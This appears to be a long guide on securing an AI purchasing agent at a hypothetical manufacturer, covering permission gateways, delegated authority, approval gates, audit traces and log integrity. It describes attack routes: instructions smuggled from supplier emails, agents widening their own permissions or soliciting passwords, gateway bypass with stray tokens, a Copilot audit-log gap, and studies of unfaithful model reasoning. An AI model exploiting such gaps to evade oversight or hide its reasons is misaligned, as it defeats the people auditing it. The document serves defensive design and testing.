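The gateway also needs a rule for when a lookup fails. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, distinguishes a search that finds nothing from one that fails. If the contract database is offline, the gateway might find no contract price to compare and let the order through. It should hold the order instead. In Song's example, an agent that publishes product reviews sends them to a pending queue when the service that checks its rules is unavailable. The example is invented, so it doesn't test how well the rule works.

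The check in step 6 matters if someone bypasses the gateway. Podala Narasimha gives an example from Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. An agent may change how many copies of a program are running, but Kubernetes itself refuses any agent's request to reduce the number to zero. This limit still applies if an attacker steals a credential and contacts Kubernetes directly. The design also blocks most of the agent's network connections, so it can reach little besides the gateway and the model.

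A gateway alone wouldn't have saved PocketOS's database if the coding agent could still have found a powerful token on the user's machine and used it to reach the hosting company. The manufacturer therefore has to remove old keys and close routes that bypass the gateway when it installs one. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of attacks stopped or time lost, so the argument for this design rests on reasoning.

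A gateway also can't catch every mistake. It can check that an order for 500 brackets at $8 each is permitted, but not whether the factory needs that many.

### Redesigning the agent's access

The purchasing agent currently uses a buyer's login and needs its own identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, says that sharing personal and company credentials with agents is common and leaves gaps in accountability. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The manufacturer could then suspend the agent without locking out the buyer.

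The agent's authority should also be traceable to a person. Delegated authority is permission that an agent uses on behalf of a named person or unit, within stated limits. One way to carry it uses OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets one program act for someone in another without their password. In Podala Narasimha's design, the gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that names both the user and the agent. The receiving system then allows only what both may do:

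permitted actions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

In the government agencies' scenario, an employee gets an update agent to delete the firewall logs. Limiting the agent to actions that the employee is also permitted to take would prevent this, because the agent has permission to delete logs but the employee doesn't.

The rule is harder to apply when a supplier's email starts the agent, because the supplier has no rights in the purchasing system. The agent's authority has to come from a standing grant by the head of purchasing. She can commit $50,000, so her own permissions would barely restrict the agent, and the grant must set lower limits. It should also name a successor or lapse when she leaves.

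*Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) goes further and requires that the person can always do at least one thing the agent can't. In a test on invented company data, its prototype stopped all five attacks, while permissions based only on job roles stopped four. The role-based system let an agent email confidential prices because the employee's role allowed email. The prototype stopped this by requiring strong approval for sending email, so it didn't have to recognise confidential prices. At the manufacturer, a rule like that would also hold hundreds of routine requests for quotations for approval.

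Permissions should last only as long as the task. NIST points out that ordinary API keys and bearer tokens work for anyone who obtains them, and that people often leave them in configuration files and logs. Suppose a thief with the agent's key can place a $4,000 order every six minutes. Without a limit on the running total, a key that works for a day would allow 240 orders worth $960,000, while a permission that covers one order and expires after ten minutes would allow only $4,000. The manufacturer can reduce the risk further by keeping the keys in the gateway, so the agent never holds a key to the purchasing system.

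The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them and checking each request at a central policy service. The check has to cover exactly what the agent will change. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that identifies the exact target before authorising an action, then confirms at the moment of use that the action reaches it. A purchasing rule, for example, should identify a supplier by record number, because two suppliers can have similar names.

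Finally, the agent must not be able to expand its own permissions. The agencies would bar agents from changing their own privileges. When one agent delegates to another, the agencies would also require an expiry time and a record of the chain of grants. An agent blocked from the settings page could still gain the same power by editing the approved supplier list, its standing instructions or the gateway's rules.

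An agent could also ask a person for more access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, lets an agent ask its user for input. NIST warns that an agent could use this to request a password and then impersonate the user. The protocol includes a warning against requesting sensitive information this way, but the manufacturer should also tell its buyers never to type a password into a conversation with an agent.

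### Shrinking authority when agents delegate

An agent that passes work to another should be able to pass on only part of its authority. For example, if the purchasing agent asks a helper to buy one type of bracket, the helper needs permission to buy that bracket but not to match invoices. The helper's authority should also end no later than the purchasing agent's.

Money needs an additional rule. If the purchasing agent has $6,000 left to spend with a supplier this week and gives two helpers $6,000 each, neither has more authority than the agent that appointed it. Together they can spend $12,000. The company has to divide the amount or count both helpers' orders against one total:

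- each helper's permissions ⊆ the delegating agent's permissions
- each helper's expiry ≤ the delegating agent's expiry
- the helpers' combined spending ≤ the delegating agent's remaining limit.

Software can enforce the first two rules with credentials that let a holder add restrictions but not remove them. Zhou and Zhang cite several designs of this kind. In some of them, a model selects the permissions for the task. The cryptography guarantees that the helper has no more authority than the agent that appointed it, but the model may still have selected more permissions than the task needs.

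The third rule requires a shared spending total. A credential can specify a limit of $3,000, but the receiving system can't account for the other helper's spending unless something adds up both helpers' orders.

Withdrawing authority is also more complicated when agents delegate. A helper agent may continue to work after the purchasing agent has changed its plan, so Song's method rechecks authority at every handoff, and the manufacturer should also recheck it at every action. A helper may also serve several departments. Zhou and Zhang describe a method that keeps such an agent available as long as one independent grant of authority is still valid, so a price-lookup agent could stop working for purchasing but continue working for sales.

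### The state of identity standards

The main components for agent identity exist, but standards for passing limited authority along a chain of agents are less mature. The table is based on NIST's account.

| Standard | What it contributes | State |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Lets a program act for someone without their password | Available |
| SPIFFE | Gives each running program a cryptographic identity | Available |
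| Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Makes a stolen token useless without the matching key | Available |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Describes a specific permission in detail, such as one payment of a set amount | Available |
| AuthZEN | Gives systems a common way to ask a separate policy service for a decision | Available |
| WIMSE | Extends program identities across several systems | Emerging |
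| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Uses a company's sign-on service to obtain access to another application | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry authority along a chain of people and agents, and shrink it at each step | Emerging |

A product that "supports OAuth" may still give an agent far too much access. Zhou and Zhang find that the emerging agent protocols standardise authentication and broad categories of permission, but leave detailed limits to other mechanisms. A category such as "create orders" doesn't restrict the supplier or the amount. The manufacturer should ask a vendor to show that an agent with permission to place one $4,000 order can't use it to place a second.

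NIST's project on AI agent identity and authorization is at an early stage. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed to demonstrate how existing standards could work for agents. They asked how to set minimal access when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to connect an agent's identity with that of the person who approves its actions. NIST plans to finish with a practice guide that includes examples built from commercial technology.

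The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference session description. The project belongs to NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which has published a summary of the responses. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments" and still presents the draft project description as a later step. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper used "AI".

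The guide probably won't help much with suppliers' agents, because Booth and colleagues limit the initial work to agents inside an enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. For now, the manufacturer has to treat an email from a supplier's agent like any other email from outside.

### Splitting the purchasing agent into three roles

In this hypothetical example, the manufacturer can restore separation of duties by splitting the purchasing agent into a quotation agent, an ordering agent and a payment agent, each with its own identity and credentials.

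The division should also keep untrusted text away from powerful actions. Podala Narasimha draws on a rule of thumb that an agent usually does serious harm only when it reads text that outsiders can influence, can reach confidential data or powerful functions, and can send information out or alter a system. The quotation agent has to read supplier emails, so it shouldn't be able to place orders. It passes a quotation to the ordering agent as a supplier number, part number, quantity, price and date. A free-text "notes" field would undermine this separation, because an attacker could use it to send instructions from the email to the ordering agent.

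| Action | Quotation agent | Ordering agent | Payment agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read supplier email and use the delivery tracker | Yes | No | No | Buyers read it too |
| Send a standard request for a quotation | Yes | No | No | A buyer sends anything that accepts terms |
| File a quotation in fixed fields | Yes | Read only | No | Buyers can correct it |
| Create an order | No | Yes, within limits | No | A buyer approves held orders |
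| Record a delivery | No | No | No | Warehouse clerk |
| Match an invoice with the order, receipt and contract | No | No | Yes | An accounts clerk handles differences |
| Open a request to change bank details, with the original email attached | Yes | No | No | One clerk calls the supplier and enters the change; a colleague confirms it |
| Release a payment | No | No | No | Finance department |
| Change limits, agents' instructions or the approved supplier list | No | No | No | One person proposes, another approves |

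The payment agent also reads documents from outside the company, namely suppliers' invoices. A misleading invoice might cause it to report a match that doesn't exist, so the payment software should itself confirm that the order and the warehouse receipt exist, that the quantities agree and that the price is no higher than in the contract.

The order for brackets at $9.50, which the original agent both placed and matched, would now go through two independent price checks. The gateway would compare the order with the contract and hold it. If a buyer approved the order by mistake, the payment software would make the same comparison when the invoice arrived.

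The table below assumes that an attacker controls one part of the process and wants the company to overpay for contracted goods, pay for goods that never arrive, or send a supplier's money to a false account.

| Under the attacker's control | What the attacker can still do | What prevents the fraudulent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation agent | File a false price, or open a false request to change bank details | The contract check, and the clerk's call to the number on file |
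| Ordering agent | Order unneeded parts from approved suppliers, up to the limits | The contract check, and no receipt for parts that don't arrive |
| Payment agent | Report a false match | The payment software's own check of the order, receipt and contract |
| One buyer's login | Approve a bad order | The buyer can't record a delivery, match an invoice or change bank details |

No single compromise in the table is enough to complete one of these frauds, but an attacker can still cause a loss. A compromised ordering agent could order large quantities of real parts that nobody needs, and only the order limits and running totals would contain the cost. Goods without a contract price lack the independent price check, so the manufacturer should send more of those orders to a buyer.

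The gateway is a more attractive target than any of the agents, because it can both create orders and match invoices. It shouldn't be able to record deliveries or change bank details, and a different administrator should manage the checks in the payment software. The three agents may also share a vendor and a model, in which case an attack on the vendor could affect all of them.

### What a sound approval gate does

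An approval gate holds an action until a person decides, then enforces the decision. It can fail even if the person makes the right choice, for example if a buyer approves one order and the software sends another.

An approval should therefore apply only to the exact action and amount the buyer saw. Zhou and Zhang describe a design that ties the user's approval to a standardised description of the operation. A separate program holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out only the matching operation. The manufacturer's gate could calculate a digital fingerprint from the supplier's record number, part, quantity, price and delivery address. Changing any of these would change the fingerprint and void the approval.

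Suppose the buyer approves 500 brackets from the second supplier at $8.30. If the agent then submits an order for 520, or the price rises to $8.35, the agent must request approval again. This could become tedious where quantities often change slightly, so the buyer can instead approve "up to 520 brackets at no more than $8.30", so that she, not the agent, decides what counts as a small change.

Each approval should be usable only once and should expire, perhaps at the end of the next working day or when the quotation lapses, whichever comes first. The gate should also repeat its other checks just before it places the order, in case the quality department has suspended the supplier since the buyer approved the order.

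If nobody answers by the deadline, the gate should reject the order and notify both the planner and the buyer's deputy. Treating silence as consent would let the agent spend more freely whenever the office was busy or closed. A rejected order can delay production, but the planner can ask the deputy for an urgent decision.

The agent must also be unable to answer approval requests for the buyer. It can read and send mail from the purchasing mailbox, so if the gate sends requests there and accepts a reply of "approved", the agent could approve its own orders. The buyer should approve or reject orders in a separate system, with her own login and a second proof of identity, such as a code on her phone. Signing in once per session may be enough for 60 routine reviews a week, but the manufacturer could require a new code for each unusually large order.

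### Approval channels on four platforms

In April 2026, Mouzouni checked the approval methods of four enterprise agent platforms against three conditions. The approval channel had to be outside the environment where the agent runs, the agent had to have no read or write access to it, and the approver had to use a separate authentication factor. None of the platforms met all three.

| Platform | How a person approves | Outside the agent's environment? | Closed to the agent? | Separate factor? |
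|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Replies to an Outlook email | Partly | No | No |
| Salesforce Agentforce | Takes over in the same conversation | No | No | No |
| AWS Bedrock | Confirms through the agent's own session | No | No | No |
| Google Vertex AI | Confirms within the agent's own session | No | No | No |

Mouzouni's comparison is based on the published documentation of four products. The documentation he examined doesn't describe a fully separate approval channel, though a customer may be able to add one. The comparison isn't evidence that an agent on any of these products has forged an approval. Mouzouni also has a reason to emphasise the gap, because he proposes his own system to fill it. The products may have changed since April.

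The second condition is also stricter than necessary in some cases. Copilot Studio fails it because later steps can read the approver's response. Reading the response is harmless by itself, since an agent usually has to learn whether the buyer said yes. It would be dangerous for the agent to read a one-time code before the buyer uses it, or to write the answer itself. A company evaluating a platform should ask about each of these three abilities separately.

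AWS's AgentCore can apply fixed rules outside the agent's code, which Mouzouni considers the strongest policy isolation of the four. The rules allow or deny an action but don't send it to a person for approval through a separate channel. The manufacturer could combine rules like these with approvals in its purchasing system.

Mouzouni's prototype passed all eight of its approval tests. It rejected expired codes, reused codes and 100 wrong codes, and never included a code in a response the agent could read. The tests are easy to copy, but Mouzouni ran them on his own software and only simulated the outside channel, so they don't establish that the design is secure in a real company.

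### An audit of approvals and rejections

Most discussion of approval focuses on stopping what a person has rejected. The audit *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) also examined whether agents finish what a person has approved. Both tests are necessary because an agent could pass every rejection test by doing nothing, or every approval test by carrying out every request.

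The team ran 100 customer service cases from a simulated online shop with each of three models, once with an approval and once with a rejection, starting from the same records each time. The cases involved actions such as cancelling orders and changing addresses. Many were deliberately awkward, for example because the customer approved one action and rejected another, or approved something that the agent had to finish later. The team checked the shop's records instead of relying on the agent's account.

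| Model | Approved work completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Seven of the 300 approvals were therefore left unfinished. In one case, the model confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order. In another, it cancelled one order and then asked again about a second that the customer had already approved. Not all seven were clearly mistakes, as one model stopped because an exchange would change the price, which a careful buyer would want it to do.

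Deng and colleagues chose the cases to expose problems, so 7 in 300 isn't an estimate of how often approvals fail in companies. The zeros are encouraging but don't prove that the models never ignore a rejection. Even if the cases are treated as a random sample, the 95 percent interval for each model's failure rate extends to 3.7 percent when there are no failures in 100 cases.

The team ran 3,300 more tests with approvals only, some with different prompts, and 68 were incomplete. Restating the exact approved action raised GPT-6.1-Sol's score on a matched set from 142 to 150 out of 150. It didn't consistently help Claude Haiku 5.5, so the team treats it as a way to diagnose the problem and doesn't claim it is a general fix.

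The software around the models caused more serious failures. Deng and colleagues tested several frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents:

- In Google's Agent Development Kit, a person approved two cancellations in one combined reply. Only one went through, in all three tasks and with all three models. Separate replies worked.
- In CrewAI, 336 of 672 approved actions never happened after the software paused and resumed. The approval was still on record, but the software had lost track of the work it applied to. A repair completed all 672.
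- In Agno, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a reserve remained. Another payment then used up the reserve, and the transfer went ahead anyway in all four approved test cases with each model. In another four, the software executed a transfer after the person had withdrawn it.

These tests show that the faults exist in particular versions under particular conditions. They don't establish that half of all CrewAI approvals fail, because the 672 runs reuse 42 source cases and concentrate on difficult transitions. Replays of saved requests through other frameworks, OpenAI Agents SDK and LangGraph, lost no approvals in the valid comparisons.

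A lost approval, like an ignored rejection, could be expensive for the manufacturer. If an approved order never goes out, the factory may run out of brackets. If the planner orders them again and the software then recovers the first order, the company receives both orders, 1,000 brackets in total.

The last part of the audit covered published workflows for n8n, a tool for building automations. From a collection of 5,606, the team selected 100 with approval steps that looked interpretable. They could fairly compare approval with rejection in 59 of these. Four of those 59 carried out the protected action after the person clicked "reject".

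Three of the four never checked which button the person clicked. Either way, one sent a customer a response, another queued a video for production and the third published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path correctly but then recorded the status as "Approved". All four would have passed an inspection that only looked for an approval step.

Four of the 59 selected workflows is 6.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 3 to 16 percent. This is weak evidence of how often company workflows fail, because the team didn't choose the workflows at random and companies may test or change a public workflow before using it. But the errors are simple enough that a company's own staff could easily make them, and one test of the "reject" button would have caught each one.

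### Turning the findings into acceptance tests

The manufacturer can run the following tests on a copy of its purchasing system before the agents place real orders. Testers should check for the order in that copy, because the approval screen or the agent may report the wrong result.

| Test | The system passes if | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a held order | No order appears, and its status is "rejected" | Deng and colleagues |
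| Approve a held order | Exactly one order appears, with the approved details | Deng and colleagues |
| Approve one order and reject another in the same reply | Only the approved order appears | Deng and colleagues |
| Restart the agent while an order is waiting, then approve it | The order appears once | Deng and colleagues |
| Withdraw an approval, or suspend the supplier, before the order goes out | No order appears | Deng and colleagues |
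| Change the price by one cent after approval | The gate asks for a new decision | Zhou and Zhang |
| Reuse an approval, answer after the deadline or enter a wrong code | The gate refuses each attempt | Mouzouni |
| Have the agent reply to its own approval request | The reply has no effect | Mouzouni |
| Send a forbidden order directly to the purchasing system with an agent's credential | The purchasing system refuses it | Podala Narasimha |
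| Take the contract database offline | The gateway holds new orders | Song |
| Have an agent raise its own limit, or give a helper more than it has left | The gateway refuses | Australian Signals Directorate |

One successful run isn't enough for tests that involve the model. Song recommends that an agent pass every repeated trial of a safety rule before release, because a good average can hide a dangerous failure. A gate that fails 2 percent of the time still has about a 67 percent chance (0.98²⁰) of passing 20 trials in a row. It takes about 149 trials without a failure to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 2 percent, and that conclusion applies only to conditions like those in the test.

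Most of these tests don't need the model. A script can send the gateway hundreds of invented requests in a few minutes, so the slower trials with the agent can be kept for cases where it has to keep track of an approval or finish several pieces of work. The manufacturer should rerun the full set after any change to the model, the framework, the gateway's rules or the purchasing system, because an update could fix a fault like CrewAI's or introduce a new one without changing the approval screen.

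## Keeping records that show who decided what

Suppose the buyer does approve the brackets at $9.50 by mistake. The supplier ships 500 of them and invoices $4,750, and the payment software holds the invoice because the contract price is $8. The supplier insists that the manufacturer agreed to the new price. The buyer doesn't remember the order, and the head of purchasing suspects that the agent placed it without asking anyone.

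An ordinary application log might hold one line about the order:

`14 Sep 2026, 09:14:41 | ordering-agent | create order 7731 | $4,750.00 | OK`

Older logs could attribute the agent's action to a buyer, but this log entry doesn't, because the agent now has its own identity. The entry would still look the same whether the buyer approved the order, the approval gate failed to hold it, or somebody stole the agent's credential.

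### What a trace contains

A trace is the linked record of one agent run, from the trigger through tool calls and approvals to the effects. It should let an auditor answer six questions.

| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| What started the run? | Type of trigger, sender or source, time |
| Whose authority did the agent use? | Agent's identity, the person who delegated the authority, its limits and expiry |
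| What did the agent read? | Each document and tool result, with its version |
| What did it do? | The action it proposed, the rules that software applied, the command that software sent |
| Who approved the action? | Approver, what the screen showed, decision, time |
| What changed in the business system? | New or altered records, the other party's response, any error |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a design that includes most of these fields and also records the versions of the agent's software and tools. Its list has no separate field for the trigger, so a company whose agents start work when an email arrives should add one.

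The invented trace for order 7731 might read as follows.

| Time | Entry | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 02:52 | Trigger | Email from the supplier reaches the purchasing mailbox; run 2291 starts |
| 02:52 | Authority | Standing grant from the head of purchasing; orders up to $4,000 need no approval |
| 02:53 | Read and filed | Quotation agent reads the email and files a quotation for 500 brackets at $9.50 |
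| 02:54 | Read | Ordering agent reads the quotation, the planner's request and the last order, at $8.00 |
| 02:54 | Proposed action | Order 500 at $9.50; stated reason: "the new quotation replaces the contract price" |
| 02:54 | Rule check | Gateway holds the order: price 19 percent above contract |
| 09:14 | Approval | Buyer approves with her own login and a phone code, nine seconds after opening a screen with the price warning at the top |
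| 09:14 | Command sent | Gateway submits an order for 500 at $9.50 |
| 09:14 | Effect | Purchasing system creates order 7731 |
| 11:40 | Effect | Supplier accepts |

The head of purchasing was wrong, because the gate held the order for more than six hours, until the buyer released it. The trace can't show whether she read the warning, but the nine seconds she took suggest that she read little else. The company's lawyers can use the email and the approval in the trace to argue over whether the supplier may charge more than the contract price, though these records don't settle the question.

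The trace also shows a fault that nobody had complained about. The ordering agent mentioned the contract price in its reason but never opened the contract. The manufacturer could fix this by making the gateway supply the contract with every quotation.

Records need separate entries for the proposed action, the approval, the command and the effect because any of them can differ from the others. Deng and colleagues compare these entries in order and look for the first mismatch. Suppose a buyer approved an order that was never placed. If the tool call is missing, that suggests the model lost track of the work. If the model made the call but it was never sent, the fault is probably in the software that runs the agent. An order placed after the buyer rejected it suggests that the workflow ignores the decision. Their method correctly classified 120 artificial faults and 20 clean runs, but they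 designed those cases to fit its rules, and real faults can overlap.

### One identifier across several systems

The entries above come from a mailbox, two agents, a gateway, an approval screen and a purchasing system. An investigator can combine them quickly only if each system stores the same run number. Matching by time alone is unreliable because several runs may be active at once and clocks differ.

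Some products already do this for their own events. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, every event that follows from one user prompt carries the same identifier, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. OpenTelemetry is a common standard for sending such records to monitoring software, and IMDA suggests it for tracing agents. For a run that starts with an email, the manufacturer should create the number when the email arrives and have the gateway attach it to every later request.

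A shared run number also helps catch duplicate orders caused by retries. If an agent replaces a timed-out order with two smaller ones, as in the earlier example, a search for run numbers with more than one order would find the duplication.

The supplier's software probably won't store the manufacturer's run number, but it will normally keep the order number, which the supplier needs for its invoice. The manufacturer can therefore keep a small table that links run 2291 to the email's message number, order 7731, the supplier's invoice number and eventually the bank's payment reference.

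When an agent at one company passes work to an agent at another, an ordinary reference number is weak evidence because anyone can copy it. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose that the second agent's record include a digital fingerprint of the first agent's request and a signed statement of the authority the first agent passed on. The two companies could then check that they are discussing the same request. This would require the supplier's cooperation, which a mid-sized manufacturer may not get.

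### Why the agent's explanation isn't proof

The stated reason in the trace shows that the model produced those words. It doesn't show that they describe why the model chose $9.50.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time. Those models are now old, and the same review finds reasoning models more faithful than other models, though far from perfect.

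Similar problems occur outside artificial tests that plant a hint. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model had to write a story about two shows of its choice from a list of 14. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and explained that the show had been a big hit. The study classes this as a case where the reasoning left out the cause of the choice. In other cases the reasoning gave no false cause, but a reader still couldn't have used it to predict what the model would do. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews earlier work, also reports frequent unfaithful reasoning in natural settings. It adds that a model's internal draft may be more faithful than the explanation shown to the user.

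According to *From Evidence to Action* (2026), even a complete list of what the agent read shows only whether it had support for an action, not whether the model relied on that support. The study tested ten combinations of models and agent software on invented tasks and found that agents may keep acting when researchers withhold the decisive evidence. A conflicting claim from the person making the request affected the agents more than missing evidence did. For order 7731, the manufacturer can prove that the ordering agent lacked the contract, which is more useful than the agent's explanation.

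Opinions differ on whether to keep an agent's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may expose private information, and some providers' contracts may prohibit logging it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want companies to monitor internal reasoning and flag differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does. The manufacturer could keep the reasoning for a few weeks as a source of leads, clearly labelled as the model's own account.

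An experiment is better evidence of a cause. The manufacturer could rerun the order 20 times on a test system with the original inputs and 20 times with the contract added. If the agent proposed $9.50 in 18 of the first 20 runs and two of the second 20, the missing contract probably mattered. The manufacturer can only do this if it saved the original inputs and versions. Even then, a supplier may have retired the model.

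### Gaps in commercial products

Audit logs can also be incomplete even when logging is switched on. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording that it had opened the file. He then found that a user could cause this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he points out that a departing employee could have used this to read documents without the log recording it, and that the same gap could also occur by accident.

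Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. According to Korman, Microsoft told him it had no plans to notify customers. He later learned that the chief technology officer of another security company, Zenity, had reported the problem about a year earlier. Korman's company was developing a product that used these logs, so it benefits from the publicity. However, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) accepts his account and reports that, after the fix, the same request produced a log entry that listed the file.

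Copilot was answering a person's prompt in this case, but the log of an agent running by itself can have the same kind of gap. A customer who searched the July log for a confidential file and found nothing might have concluded that Copilot hadn't read it. Logs can also contain false entries. For example, the n8n workflow from the previous section recorded a rejected action as "Approved".

Even complete logs from these products contain less than a trace does. According to Microsoft's documentation, a Copilot audit record includes the user, the time, the agent's name and version, the model and the files it read or changed. It also has a flag for suspected malicious instructions in those files. The record includes message numbers but not the text of the conversation, which an investigator has to find elsewhere.

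Anthropic's Cowork records whether a user approved or rejected each tool action, or whether it went ahead under existing permissions. But Cowork exports nothing until an administrator sets a destination, and current versions leave out prompts, responses and tool inputs by default. Administrators can include that content for sessions started from the desktop app, but not for scheduled tasks in the cloud, which start without a person and export only metadata such as times and tool names.

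Anthropic's second source of records, its Compliance API, provides full transcripts. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* reports that the API now includes those two products. This coverage is still in beta for enterprise customers, and it excludes Claude Code on the web and sessions that run through Amazon, Google or Microsoft's cloud platforms. A company that builds its agent on one of those platforms needs to get its records from that platform.

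The manufacturer should check all this before an agent's first live order. According to Anthropic's training material, a company can't go back and record what happened before it turned recording on.

### Protecting the record

Anyone who can edit the trace can change who appears responsible. The six cyber agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs. At the manufacturer, the gateway and the purchasing system should send entries to separate storage that accepts additions but no edits or deletions. An administrator who manages neither the agents nor the gateway should control that storage.

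Chained hashes make later changes visible. A hash is a digital fingerprint, like the one that ties an approval to an exact order. The software calculates each entry's hash from its own content and the previous entry's hash:

hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone edits the buyer's approval in the trace, its hash no longer matches. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple program that recalculates the hash chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

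A person with full control of the storage could edit the approval and then recalculate every later hash. Kodathala (2026), whose paper *aiAuthZ* presents a design for this kind of gateway, writes that a company can detect a complete rewrite only if it has stored the latest hash somewhere else. The manufacturer could email the latest hash to its outside accountants every night. A rewritten chain would then not match the accountants' copy.

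Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. In tests on artificial workloads, their full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. They concede that storage that can't be rewritten, combined with a hash chain, is enough for internal audits. The blockchain is mainly useful when two companies are in a dispute and never agreed on a neutral record keeper. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also points out that if a company runs its own log, outsiders still have to trust the company.

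None of this ensures that the record is complete or true. An attacker who controls the gateway can write false new entries with valid hashes, and an action that bypasses the gateway leaves no entry. In Kodathala's tests with two agent products, when the products' built-in tools remained on, the model used them for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

The manufacturer can find missing entries by comparing the traces with records that the agents don't control.

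| Compare the traces with | To find |
|---|---|
| Orders in the purchasing system | Orders without a trace, and approved orders that never appeared |
| Suppliers' monthly statements | Duplicate orders, and terms that differ from the approved ones |
| Stock counts | Recorded deliveries of goods that aren't there |
| Bank statements | Payments that no matched invoice explains, or to an unfamiliar account |

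Suppose the week's traces contain 400 orders, but the purchasing system lists 403 from the agents. The three extra orders might have been placed with an old key that somebody forgot to cancel. Software can make this comparison every hour, while the bank and supplier comparisons can be made with the monthly accounts. The bank statement is particularly good evidence because nobody at the manufacturer can edit the bank's copy.

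### Volume, privacy and retention

The cyber agencies warn that agents' long reasoning and large amounts of context produce big, repetitive logs. For a company of this size, storage is a minor cost. If each of the 400 weekly orders produced 40 entries, the manufacturer would record 832,000 entries a year. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system adds 512 bytes to each entry, or about 426 megabytes a year. If the documents the agent read averaged 20 kilobytes per entry, they would add about 17 gigabytes a year, and less if the company stored each contract once and referred to it by its hash.

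The bigger problem is that the log contains sensitive information. Supplier emails include people's names and sometimes bank details. Anthropic warns that tool inputs can contain sensitive values, and that even Cowork's metadata includes users' email addresses and error messages that may repeat part of a request. A complete log could therefore become the best place for a thief to find the manufacturer's prices.

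The usual solution is to encrypt the sensitive text and store it separately, with only its hash in the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each entry its own key, so a company can let an auditor read only three entries out of a thousand. Kodathala's design erases the encrypted text but keeps the row, so the company can honour a person's request for erasure without breaking the chain.

Keeping every record forever also creates a legal burden. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that detailed Copilot records could widen the search for evidence in a lawsuit, because the other side may ask for every file Copilot opened. The GDPR limits how long a company may keep personal data.

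By default, companies are more likely to keep too little. Microsoft keeps audit logs for non-Microsoft AI applications for 180 days. Topedia's *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (2026) gives the same period for administrators' changes to Copilot agents, or 365 days with a higher licence. Anthropic's audit-log export also covers 180 days and leaves out the titles and content of chats. A 180-day record of order 7731 would expire on 13 March 2027, before an auditor arriving in April to examine the 2026 accounts could see it.

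The manufacturer could export the entries on authority, approval and effects and keep them as long as its other purchasing records. It could delete the full text of emails and documents after a year unless somebody has disputed the order. It should ask its lawyers to confirm both periods.

### Which events need an immediate alert

With 16,000 entries a week, an alert rule that wrongly flags 1 percent of them would produce 160 false alarms a week, and staff would soon ignore all the alerts. IMDA recommends matching the response to the risk, so that some alerts can wait for a scheduled review while others should halt the agent until a person has checked them.

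A good test is how much worse the problem could get before the next review. At its usual pace, the agent could use an hour's delay to place ten more orders, worth up to $40,000, without any approval. The manufacturer might sort its events as follows.

| Response | Events |
|---|---|
| Halt the agent and call its owner | An order without a trace; an action that went ahead after a rejection; a broken hash chain; an attempt to change limits or logs; a change to bank details without both clerks |
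| Alert someone the same day | An approved order that hasn't appeared after an hour; a burst of denied or repeated tool calls; entries missing from one system |
| Review a sample later | Orders at the contract price; routine requests for quotations; single failed lookups that the agent handled correctly |

Fixed rules can detect everything in the first row, so those alerts don't depend on a model's judgment. IMDA also suggests software that looks for unusual patterns, or agents that monitor other agents. These could catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but they will also raise more false alarms, so they are better suited to choosing extra cases for the later review, alongside a random sample. The size of that sample depends on what the company wants to conclude from it.

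The company also needs someone responsible for the halt who can be reached at night. If an email starts a run at 02:52 and the alert goes to an office mailbox, the automatic stop is the only part of the response that will work before morning.

### Reconstructing a run from the records alone

The people who built an agent can usually explain a run because they remember how the system works. An auditor doesn't have that knowledge, and the builders may have left by the time of a dispute. The manufacturer should therefore test whether an outsider can explain a run without their help:

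1. Someone outside the purchasing and IT teams, perhaps an accountant from another site, receives an order number and read-only access to the records.
2. She has two hours to answer the six questions, and must cite an entry for each answer. She may not speak to the team.
3. She marks each answer as established, likely or unknown.
4. A second person, who has separately checked the business systems and interviewed the staff, compares her account with what happened.

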